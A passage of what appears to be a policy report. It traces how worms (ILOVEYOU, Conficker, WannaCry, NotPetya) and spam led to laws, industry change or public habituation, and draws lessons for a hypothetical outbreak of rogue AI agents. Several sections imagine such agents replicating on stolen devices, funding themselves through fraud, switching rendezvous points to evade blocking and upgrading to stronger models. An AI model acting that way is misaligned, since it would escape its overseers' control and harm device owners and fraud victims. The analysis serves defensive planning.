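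Congress also had real hackers to worry about, including a group of young people called the 414s. Six bills introduced after the 1983 hearings did not pass, but according to BRG's *Nervous System*, some of their ideas went into a broad crime law that passed in 1984. The computer-crime part of that law, the first at the federal level, was fairly narrow and dealt with classified information, financial records and trespassing on government computers. The 1986 act added offences, including the one used against Morris, and extended some of them to crimes involving computers in more than one state. In 1996 Congress widened the act again, and as the internet grew it came to cover almost any connected computer.

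The phrase that caused the most trouble covered people who had permission to use a computer but exceeded it. Prosecutors could argue that an employee who looked something up for a forbidden purpose had committed a federal crime. By the same reasoning, shopping on an office computer or lying on a dating website might be a crime. Congress had wanted to protect people who opened someone else's files by mistake, but that protection did not help anyone who deliberately used a computer and broke a rule about its use.

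In 2011 federal prosecutors used the act, among other laws, to charge Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles through MIT's network. Swartz killed himself at 26, in January 2013, before the case came to trial. Business Insider's *How The 'Computer Wizard' Who Created The First Internet Virus Got Off* describes the calls for reform that followed and compares the controversy with the reaction to Morris's prosecution. Morris was teaching at MIT by then. A bill to narrow the act, known as Aaron's Law, failed in Congress.

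The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021. It ruled by six votes to three that a Georgia police officer had not broken the act by taking money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that people must enter a part of the computer that is closed to them to break this law. Using information for a forbidden purpose is not enough if they were entitled to obtain it. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* quotes the majority's objection that the government's interpretation could turn "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals. The Court did not decide what exactly a person must get past to count as breaking in.

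Some federal law against computer intrusion was clearly necessary, and without it prosecutors would have had trouble charging Morris. But Congress used vague terms, and the Supreme Court didn't limit one of them until 35 years later. A law passed in a hurry after a rogue AI outbreak could have the same defect. A ban on making an AI system copy itself, for instance, could stop researchers from running the tests that show how close models are to copying themselves on their own.

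### What had changed by November 1990

Network monitors recorded the worm's last infection attempt in early December 1988. The worm led to no new binding federal rule. Two bills in the House of Representatives would have dealt specifically with computer viruses, but neither became law. Morris was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which was already in force when the worm was released.

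The worm changed what people did, so it counts as a galvanizing event, but only barely. Before it, nobody knew where to report an attack on the internet. By 1990 researchers could call CERT, and several other organisations were running or setting up emergency teams. Spafford recalls that his advisers had told him applied computer security research had no future, and that the worm convinced a lot of people otherwise. These changes made it easier to respond to the next attack but did little to make one less likely.

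Even the improvement in response was limited. In 2003 Spafford judged that CERT had played little part in dealing with several recent worms and viruses. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that Jack Brock, a GAO official, said in July 1989 that security had improved since the worm. In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU outbreak, he testified to Congress again and called for "Improved Alert and Coordination Capabilities" in the title of his testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock 2000).

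## Worldwide worms from ILOVEYOU to Conficker

ILOVEYOU, the subject of Brock's testimony in May 2000, was one of at least six worms that spread around the world between 2000 and 2009. Repeated outbreaks might make people get used to worms, as Downs's theory suggests, or lose patience with whoever made them possible. Microsoft eventually changed how it wrote software, while millions of computers stayed infected and few people minded.

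### ILOVEYOU and the law that came too late

ILOVEYOU arrived on 4 May 2000 as an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, with what looked like a love letter attached. If the recipient opened the attachment on a Windows computer, the worm overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in their Microsoft Outlook address book. BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives a reported total of 45 million infected machines. The British Parliament shut down its email for several hours.

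The American government's warnings mostly came too late. The FBI's alert centre heard about the worm at 5:45am and spent two hours trying to confirm it, because most new viruses turn out to be fairly harmless. Brock testified that 12 of 20 federal agencies first learned of the worm from their own users, and only two from the federal alert service. Some agencies then blocked every email that mentioned ILOVEYOU, including advice on dealing with the worm. Seven agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they did not use Outlook.

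Investigators traced the worm to Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila. The BBC reported that twenty years later, in an interview for a book on cybercrime, he admitted writing it to steal passwords because he could not afford internet access. He said he had not expected it to reach Europe or the United States, although he had chosen the love letter because it would tempt people anywhere.

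The Philippines had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged de Guzman under a law normally used for credit card fraud. They dropped the case in August, as Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) reported. By then the Philippine Congress had passed *Republic Act No. 8792*, which punishes hacking, including the introduction of viruses, with six months to three years in prison and a fine. The new law could not apply to his earlier actions.

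Cutler (2000) reported in *Philippines / Cyber Law* that the bill had waited four years, partly because legislators did not understand it, and then passed about a month after the worm. This is a very good example of the pattern Kingdon described. Most of the act deals with other matters, such as whether an electronic document can replace a paper one, and a lawyer told Cutler that it was already out of date. But the act was a binding rule, so ILOVEYOU still counts as a galvanizing event in the Philippines.

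### Four more worms and some doubtful figures

In July 2001, Code Red infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Nimda followed in September and spread through email, websites and office networks. In January 2003, Slammer infected most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes and put some American cash machines out of action. Blaster, which appeared that August, carried a message telling Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, to stop making money and fix his software. Microsoft had already published patches for the flaws these worms used, but many people had not installed them.

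Congress held repeated hearings on computer attacks. Keith Rhodes of GAO testified about Code Red in August 2001, his third appearance on a specific outbreak in under two and a half years. At the first two, he had warned that the next attack would probably spread faster and do more damage. A Senate subcommittee counted seven hearings it had held on computer attacks and critical infrastructure since 1997 (U.S. Senate, 2004). Congress passed a law on the security of federal agencies' computers, but it put no new duty on the companies that sold the software.

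Nobody knows what the worms cost. Estimates for ILOVEYOU ran from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock said GAO had no basis for commenting on the total. GAO's *Information Security* (2001), the text of Rhodes's testimony, nevertheless put ILOVEYOU at more than $8 billion and Code Red at more than $2.4 billion. Both figures came from one private firm, Computer Economics, which counted lost productivity as well as repairs. Its Code Red estimate works out to about $2,500 for each of the 975,000 servers it counted as infected. Rhodes credited the firm in a footnote, but the summary published with his testimony states the Code Red figure as fact.

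### How Microsoft changed course

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that security now came before new features. His reasons were partly commercial. eWeek quotes his warning that customers would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work.

Sceptics had good reason to doubt Gates. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as the start of Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top of the company. Gates cited a change to Outlook as his example of progress, but The Register objected that Microsoft had made it only after "years of grinding public humiliation".

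Microsoft did change its practices. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers stopped development for all of February 2002 to take security training. Microsoft then introduced the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security requirements for teams writing software. Other teams complained that it was too centred on Windows, so the company adapted it for them, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In August 2004 Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on a firewall by default and urged people to accept automatic updates. Windows XP had included a firewall from the start, but it was normally off. If it had been on, it would probably have protected most home computers from Blaster.

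This is the clearest case from these years of outbreaks changing a developer's conduct without a new law. It fits Baumgartner and Jones better than Downs, because Microsoft acted after repeated damage to its reputation. Blame fell on one company, whose chairman could order thousands of people to change their work. The worms were not the only influence. *Trustworthy Computing ten years on* (2012), a blog post by Stepto, a former employee, also mentions the terrorist attacks of 2001 as background to the memo. The new methods did not catch every flaw, and Conficker later got into Windows through another buffer overflow.

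If an AI company's own agents caused an outbreak and its customers threatened to leave, the company might react as Microsoft did. The developer of an open-weight model would be in a weaker position because, unlike Microsoft with Windows, it could not send fixes to copies already downloaded.

### How defenders contained Conficker

Microsoft released an urgent patch for Windows on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared. By one estimate, 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Conficker infected British, French and German military computers and some hospital equipment. Most estimates of the number of infected machines were above five million, and one was as high as 15 million.

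A computer infected with Conficker mostly waited for instructions. Every day it calculated a new list of 250 domain names, the addresses people type to reach a website, and tried to contact them. Conficker's author could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to control the infected machines. Researchers soon worked out how to calculate the list too, but they had to block every name on it to prevent this.

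In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and the firms that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees. The group registered the domain names before the worm's author could and directed them to its own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded each infected computer that connected but gave it no instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review based on interviews with 15 members, reports that even the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block names ending in .cn.

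Conficker's author responded within weeks. A new version generated 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. Each computer tried 500 of them, so if the group missed a single name, the author could have reached about 1 percent of the machines in a day. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that ran those domains to cooperate, and nearly all of them did. But in March the group failed to block two or three of the older version's names (the review gives both numbers), and the author moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

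The new version was due to start contacting the domain names on its longer list on 1 April, and journalists treated the date as a possible catastrophe. Nothing visible happened, and they lost interest. A week later the worm's author installed a program that sold fake anti-virus software. Blocking domain names did not prevent this, because infected computers could by then pass updates directly to one another. Close to a million people bought the fake product for $50 to $100, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

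### What the American government contributed

One member of the group described the American government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Most of those who discussed this with the Rendon Group said they gave officials information and got none back. Staff from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Some members found that classified briefings had copied their research word for word without credit. President Barack Obama called the response to Conficker disorganised, and members took him to mean the federal agencies.

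These volunteers were judging their own work as well as the government's, so their account may be a little one-sided. But the Department of Homeland Security commissioned the review, which does credit the government in places. Federal money paid for important analysis of the worm at SRI International, a research institute, and members found the police cooperative. They disagreed about whether the government should have done more, and some thought American leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries.

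The law also limited what defenders could do. Rodney Joffe, who came to lead the group, complained that they couldn't release a program to disable malicious software because a Canadian law prohibited running programs on a computer without its owner's permission. The same problem could arise if someone wrote a program to remove rogue AI agents from household devices.

The group had not planned for a long campaign, and its members wore themselves out. Many worked nights and weekends on top of full-time jobs. One member thought Zeus, a program criminals used for theft, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker". Two rogue AI outbreaks at once could strain the same few specialists even more.

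### Six years of cleaning up

The Working Group thought its greatest failure was in cleaning up the infected computers. Asghari and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied how quickly people had removed the worm and whether national campaigns had helped. Conficker suited this study because its author had abandoned it, so changes in the number of infected computers mainly reflected the clean-up.

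Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses, which can make one infected computer look like several. To reduce this error, they averaged the number of addresses seen per hour and divided it by each country's broadband subscribers. They then fitted a curve to each country's figures to estimate how fast infections grew, how high they rose and how fast they declined.

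After the peak, Conficker infections in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, infections take about eighteen months to halve and almost ten years to fall by 99 percent. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that owners of infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

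Germany, Australia, Japan and a few other countries had set up national centres to combat botnets. Internet providers would tell customers about infections, and the centres would help remove them. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, peaked or declined. Their comparison of rates of decline in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. With so few centres, the test could have missed a modest benefit, and much of Germany's work on Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010. Still, a dramatic effect seems unlikely.

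Providers may have ignored Conficker because the Working Group had made it harmless. That was short-sighted, since the same computers were open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in records of Conficker infections, though the overlap was 6 percent in a day-by-day comparison.

Differences in technological development and unlicensed software explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. Asghari and colleagues therefore consider automatic updates one of the best defences, so Microsoft's decision to promote them in 2004 looks more useful than the later national campaigns.

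By late 2010, two years after Conficker appeared, infections were near their peak in most countries but public attention had faded, a clear case of normalization. The outbreak did lead ICANN to create a formal way to waive its fees in future attacks.

### What would carry over to AI agents

The Working Group could contain Conficker because infected computers depended on instructions from elsewhere. Agents running their own model on captured machines could make their own decisions, so cutting them off from a controller would not stop them. Researchers could also predict Conficker's domain names months ahead because a fixed calculation produced them. AI agents that needed to contact one another could choose new places to do so, leaving defenders with no list to block. Agents that relied on a company's model would be much easier to stop because the company could close their accounts.

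AI agents could also adapt faster. Conficker's author released five versions in less than five months, and each had to reach the infected machines before it could take effect. An agent could change its methods on a single machine as soon as they stopped working. The Conficker Working Group had to be nearly perfect even against Conficker, and its members doubted that it could have held out against a truly determined author.

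Rogue agents would have some disadvantages, though. Conficker used little computing power, so owners had few reasons to notice it. Even a small AI model needs far more, and many neglected computers could not run one at a useful speed. Agents that fund themselves through fraud would also keep giving people reasons to act against them. Conficker may have lasted so long partly because it did almost nothing to annoy anyone after 2009.

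Neglected machines would be as much of a problem with AI as they were with Conficker. In the invented television-box outbreak, defenders had to clear about 16 percent of the infected boxes a day just to stop growth. Conficker's median decline works out to about 0.13 percent a day. That figure understates the cleanup rate because it is net of new infections, and people would presumably try harder against agents that were stealing money. But 16 percent is more than a hundred times higher, and the devices' owners may not know that updates exist.

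## How spam became a background cost

In the late 2000s, hijacked computers sent most of the world's spam, or unsolicited bulk email. Spam built up over years rather than becoming famous through a single outbreak. It made people furious and then largely dropped out of conversation, although nearly half of all email is still spam. People could come to accept a rogue AI outbreak in much the same way.

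### Outrage, a prediction and a weak law

In April 1994 two American immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services on thousands of online discussion groups. Complaints from readers repeatedly crashed their internet provider's servers, and the provider closed their account. By 2003 the anger had spread far beyond early internet users. In a survey that year by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a quarter of American email users said spam had made them use email less.

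Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in January 2004, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." Two of his ideas for solving it never came into general use. One was to make a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, which would hardly affect an ordinary person but would slow down anyone sending millions. The other was to charge senders a fee that recipients could waive for people they wanted to hear from.

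Congress had just passed the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which took effect on 1 January 2004. The act, which critics called the "You Can Spam" Act, allowed companies to send advertising to people who had never asked for it, until those people told them to stop. Senders had to identify themselves honestly, avoid misleading subject lines, include a postal address and offer a way to opt out. The act overrode most stricter state laws, including one in California that would have required the recipient's permission first. Ordinary recipients could not sue under it.

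The criminologist Alex Kigerl examined about two million spam messages from 1998 to 2008 and found that the act had no visible effect on the amount of spam and that spammers did not become more likely to follow its rules. Prosecutors sent a few large spammers to prison, but the act mostly constrained companies that could be identified and located, and people who sent spam through hijacked computers could ignore it.

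CAN-SPAM was a binding rule, so the anger about spam was galvanizing by the two-year test. But the rule mainly set the conditions under which advertisers could keep sending unsolicited email.

### How filters hid the problem

Mail providers did far more than Congress to protect users from spam. They blocked computers known to send it, checked messages for suspicious wording, and moved suspected spam to a folder that few people opened.

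Spammers adapted to each new defence. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how blocking known senders pushed spammers towards hijacked computers, which encouraged large botnets. When filters began to recognise the content of spam, spammers varied every message and sent even more. One estimate put spam at over 120 billion messages a day. Yet in 2007 Pew found that Americans were reporting more spam than before and minding it less.

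The burden of spam had moved from the people who read email to the companies that delivered it. These companies paid for filters, staff and extra computers, and presumably recovered the money from customers or advertisers. Someone who deletes two unwanted messages a week has little reason to ask how much the companies spend to block the rest.

Spam has also become a smaller share of email. Kaspersky, a security company, counted 44.99 percent of global email as spam in 2025. Its figure for 2012 was 72.1 percent, according to Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013). The earlier part of this decline was due partly to better defences and partly to some advertisers having a cheaper, legal alternative. Kaspersky estimated that getting one person to click a link cost about $4.45 through spam and 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement.

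### One sale in 12.5 million messages

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how spam could pay. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders from its operators to the computers sending spam, and they changed the links in some of the messages. Anyone who clicked an altered link reached a harmless copy of the advertised website, where the researchers could count visits and attempted purchases.

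Over 26 days, researchers followed almost 350 million spam messages advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, one for every 12.5 million messages. All but one of them wanted male-enhancement products, and the 28 orders came to $2,731.88. Paper advertising mail, by comparison, gets a response from about 2 percent of recipients.

Sending that much spam at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages would have cost more than $25,000, around ten times what the orders were worth. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. The researchers had handled only about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their results to other spam because they had studied one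 botnet and very few sales.

Like spammers, rogue AI agents on stolen computers could keep going on a success rate that would ruin a legitimate business. But their margins might also be thin, and Kanich and colleagues thought thin margins made spammers vulnerable to new defences.

Spammers earned far less than spam cost other people. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States and the revenue estimate covers the whole world.

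Stolen money could likewise be a small part of the cost of a rogue AI outbreak. In the slow outbreak imagined earlier, agents steal $360 million a year. At the ratio for spam, the total cost would be $36 billion. There is no reason to expect the same ratio, but companies would have to pay for defences even if the agents never robbed them.

### Four months without McColo

Security researchers believed that servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, controlled botnets that sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reported that Brian Krebs, a security writer for the Washington Post, spent months collecting evidence about the company and took it to the two firms that connected it to the internet. The firms cut McColo off on 11 November 2008.

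The hijacked computers were still infected, but they no longer received instructions. Google (2009) recorded a 70 percent fall in spam, and Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of known spam sources, recorded about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocking known senders, so they had never counted much of the spam that disappeared.

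Some people hardly noticed the difference after McColo was shut down. According to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found that some filtering methods worked less well after the shutdown, apparently because McColo's botnets had sent much of the spam that was easiest to block.

Spam began to rise again within two weeks. According to Google, it had risen 156 percent between November and January 2009, an increase that would put it at roughly three-quarters of its old level. It returned to its old level in the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. eWeek quoted Google's Amanda Kleha, who thought spammers were changing their methods so that nobody could disrupt them the same way again.

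McColo was an unusually good target, and disconnecting it required no new law, but the benefit lasted only until the spammers rebuilt. Defenders who cut rogue AI agents off from a rented data centre might also gain a few months, which would help only if they used the time to clean up the infected machines or close the agents' other sources of income.

### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the business that would be harder for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops.

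A single sale could involve many companies. On 27 October 2010, for example, a botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a domain registered in Russia and led to a website hosted in Brazil. A server in Turkey took the order, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

Spammers could easily replace most of these companies. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. But few banks would knowingly handle this kind of business, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software in the study. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a regularly updated list.

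Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of well-known brands began buying from the shops to find out which banks handled the shops' payments. They then complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless* by placing their own orders over two years. Accounts named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. An undercover purchase cost a few tens of dollars, but a shop that lost an account could also lose money the bank was holding back against refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

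Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, because one large software company pursued every new account they opened. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later the same person reported that all the sales programmes had closed. This was a slight exaggeration, since at least two survived by dropping that company's products.

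Online pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away real buyers. One advertiser said only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. A few sellers tried Bitcoin without much success, although ransomware gangs later showed that people will use it when they have no choice.

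McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing sellers' bank accounts "here and there" only raised the sellers' costs, while relentless pressure could make them give up. The researchers did not measure whether people received less spam as a result. Closing accounts was still a more promising approach than disconnecting McColo, because a lost bank account was slow and expensive to replace. But it might do little against rogue AI agents that stole their computing power instead of buying it.

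### Control and habit

People can stop worrying about a harm because defenders keep paying to control it and much less of it reaches them. They can also stop worrying because they have got used to it and no longer expect anyone to reduce it, even though it is about as bad as before. News coverage and opinion polls may look the same in both cases, so somebody has to keep measuring what happens to the victims to tell them apart.

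Advertising spam is mostly under control, though at great expense. Phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or employer to steal passwords or money, looks more like something people have grown used to. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the last quarter of 2025 describes this pace as "high but steady". Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* found that malicious software, spam and phishing attacks together had grown by 60 percent in a year. Neither count suggests that phishing is going away, though they don't measure how much money people lost.

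Filters can also make a harm harder to measure. APWG recorded 45 percent fewer spam campaigns in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. It noted that email systems were stopping users from forwarding phishing messages to it, so the fall may not reflect what criminals were sending. If companies filtered out a rogue AI's scams, researchers could similarly have a poor idea of how many agents were still running.

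### Whether filters could keep up with better agents

Filters have kept email usable for more than twenty years despite spammers' attempts to get around them. The companies that run these filters would also have AI, probably better AI than agents running on stolen household devices. This is a good reason to think people could tolerate a population of weak rogue agents for a long time.

But spam was unusually easy to filter because spammers had to send enormous numbers of similar messages, most of which passed through companies that could compare them. A capable agent could study one person and write one convincing message. Criminals already use AI for some of this work. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, says in *Spam email attacks rise 15% globally, Kaspersky reports* that generative AI lets attackers adapt phishing messages to particular targets with very little effort. Agents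 could also break into computers without sending anyone a message, and no company watches most of the world's computers the way a mail provider watches its inboxes.

The total loss from attacks that get past a filter is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share the filter misses and the average loss from each success. Suppose agents make a million attempts a month, filters miss one in a thousand, and each success costs the victim $100. The monthly loss is $100,000. If better agents make ten times as many attempts and steal ten times as much each time, the loss rises to $10 million, even though the filters still stop 99.9 percent of attempts. To bring it back to $100,000, the filters would have to become a hundred times better, missing only one attempt in 100,000. They would have to improve even more if the agents also got better at evading them.

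Mail providers could protect their users by filtering spam, without finding the people who sent it. The same approach would be risky against rogue agents that could switch to a stronger model whenever a developer published one. Losses might stay low for years, giving nobody much reason to pay for a proper clean-up, and then rise quickly after a single upgrade. Defenders would therefore need to track how many agents were still running and what they could do, even while the filters were working well.

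## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers around the world and demanding payment in Bitcoin. On 27 June, NotPetya spread from Ukraine and crippled several multinational companies. Conficker had mostly sat idle on the machines it infected, but these worms stopped hospitals and ports from working. Both used a hacking tool taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying for the United States. Governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and most of the binding rules that followed were sanctions on foreigners.

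### A stolen tool and an ignored patch

The tool, EternalBlue, exploited flaws in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker run a program on another computer without needing a password or anyone to open an attachment. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaws only after losing control of the tool. People including former American intelligence officials told CyberScoop that EternalBlue would cause trouble for years.

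WannaCry combined EternalBlue with ransomware. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Paying the ransom did not unlock the files, and most victims stopped paying once this became known.

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the first evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, and WannaCry stopped locking new machines. "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky," Tom Bossert, President Donald Trump's homeland security adviser, said at a White House briefing that December.

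### The British health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It locked devices at 34 of them. At the other 46, staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, which caused problems such as a return to pen and paper. The worm also locked computers at 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

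The government had told trusts in 2014 to plan to move away from old software such as Windows XP. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's central computer systems, sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April 2017. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix anything. Most of the infected devices it identified ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so installing the patch would have protected them.

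The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Some trusts reported the attack to the local police because they did not know whom to tell. Many could not receive instructions by email, and staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. Defenders could have the same difficulty in a rogue AI outbreak if the agents were on the defenders' usual communication networks.

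### How NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine

Attackers hid NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software, as Baglow's *UK Foreign Office Condemns Russia For NotPetya* describes. Once inside a company, it used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to reach other machines. The passwords worked even on patched computers, so one unpatched machine could expose an otherwise careful company's whole network. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was to destroy data.

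NotPetya interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017’s biggest cybersecurity incidents* adds that workers at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. Paganini (2018) reports in *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack* that the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. NotPetya also hit the American drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and the delivery firm TNT Express. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month.

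### What the attacks cost

Nobody has a reliable total for either attack. The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) puts losses from WannaCry at about $4 billion without explaining the figure. American prosecutors later put them at "hundreds of millions, if not billions". The National Audit Office found that the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost the NHS, though the department later estimated £92 million.

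The most commonly quoted estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to a journalist in 2018, and the calculation is not public. In February that year, the White House had put the damage at billions of dollars, while the Australian government put the cost to international businesses at hundreds of millions.

Individual companies' losses are better documented, but the estimates still vary. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, TNT Express and a large drug maker, evidently Merck, at nearly $1 billion, but Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

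Reports are similarly unclear about where the damage fell. The security company ESET estimated Ukraine's share of NotPetya at 80 percent. PortSwigger reported this as a share of infections, while Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported it as a share of the damage. The two shares could be very different, since Maersk's losses alone may have exceeded those of thousands of small Ukrainian firms combined.

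### Seven months to name a culprit

Researchers noticed within days that WannaCry shared code with earlier North Korean programs. According to The Hill's *WH*, newspapers reported in June that the NSA suspected North Korea, and British officials publicly blamed the country in October. The White House publicly blamed North Korea on 19 December, 221 days after the attack. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Microsoft supported the accusation.

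Bossert explained the delay by saying a mistake would have done more harm than a quick answer would have done good. Investigators had to establish who had carried out the attack and on whose behalf. They compared WannaCry with tools, servers and habits they already associated with North Korean hackers, but Bossert said he could not share some of this evidence. When a reporter asked what the consequence for North Korea would be, Bossert replied that Trump had already used almost every form of pressure "short of starving the people of North Korea to death".

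Within days of the NotPetya attack, Ukraine's security service accused Russia of launching it. Ukraine's allies did not follow until 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, when Britain and then the United States blamed the Russian military. Australia agreed, but the *CSE Statement on the NotPetya Malware* (2018), from Canada's Communications Security Establishment, mentions only "actors in Russia".

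Britain and the United States published very little evidence when they blamed Russia for NotPetya. Britain's cyber security agency thought the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible and referred to "several indicators" of planning and skill, according to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*. The White House promised "international consequences" in a four-sentence statement but offered no evidence. Asked what the consequences would be, an official said, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) reported that the Russian embassy in London replied that the British had no evidence.

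The criminal charges provided more evidence. In September 2018 American prosecutors accused Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, of helping to create WannaCry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes how investigators connected email accounts, aliases, shared code and internet addresses across several attacks. In October 2020 prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. Neither North Korea nor Russia was likely to hand over the accused for trial.

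The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned the GRU and others in March 2018, and it sanctioned Park and his employer that September. The European Union created a legal framework for such sanctions in May 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against Park's employer and the GRU unit behind NotPetya, among others.

The accusations did not stop the Russian officers, if the 2020 indictment is right. Prosecutors alleged that in April 2018, two months after the accusations, the same group tried to hack the laboratories investigating the Novichok poisonings, and that it attacked targets in Georgia in 2019. There is little sign of deterrence, though the officers might have done more if nobody had named them.

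### How blame moved away from the NSA

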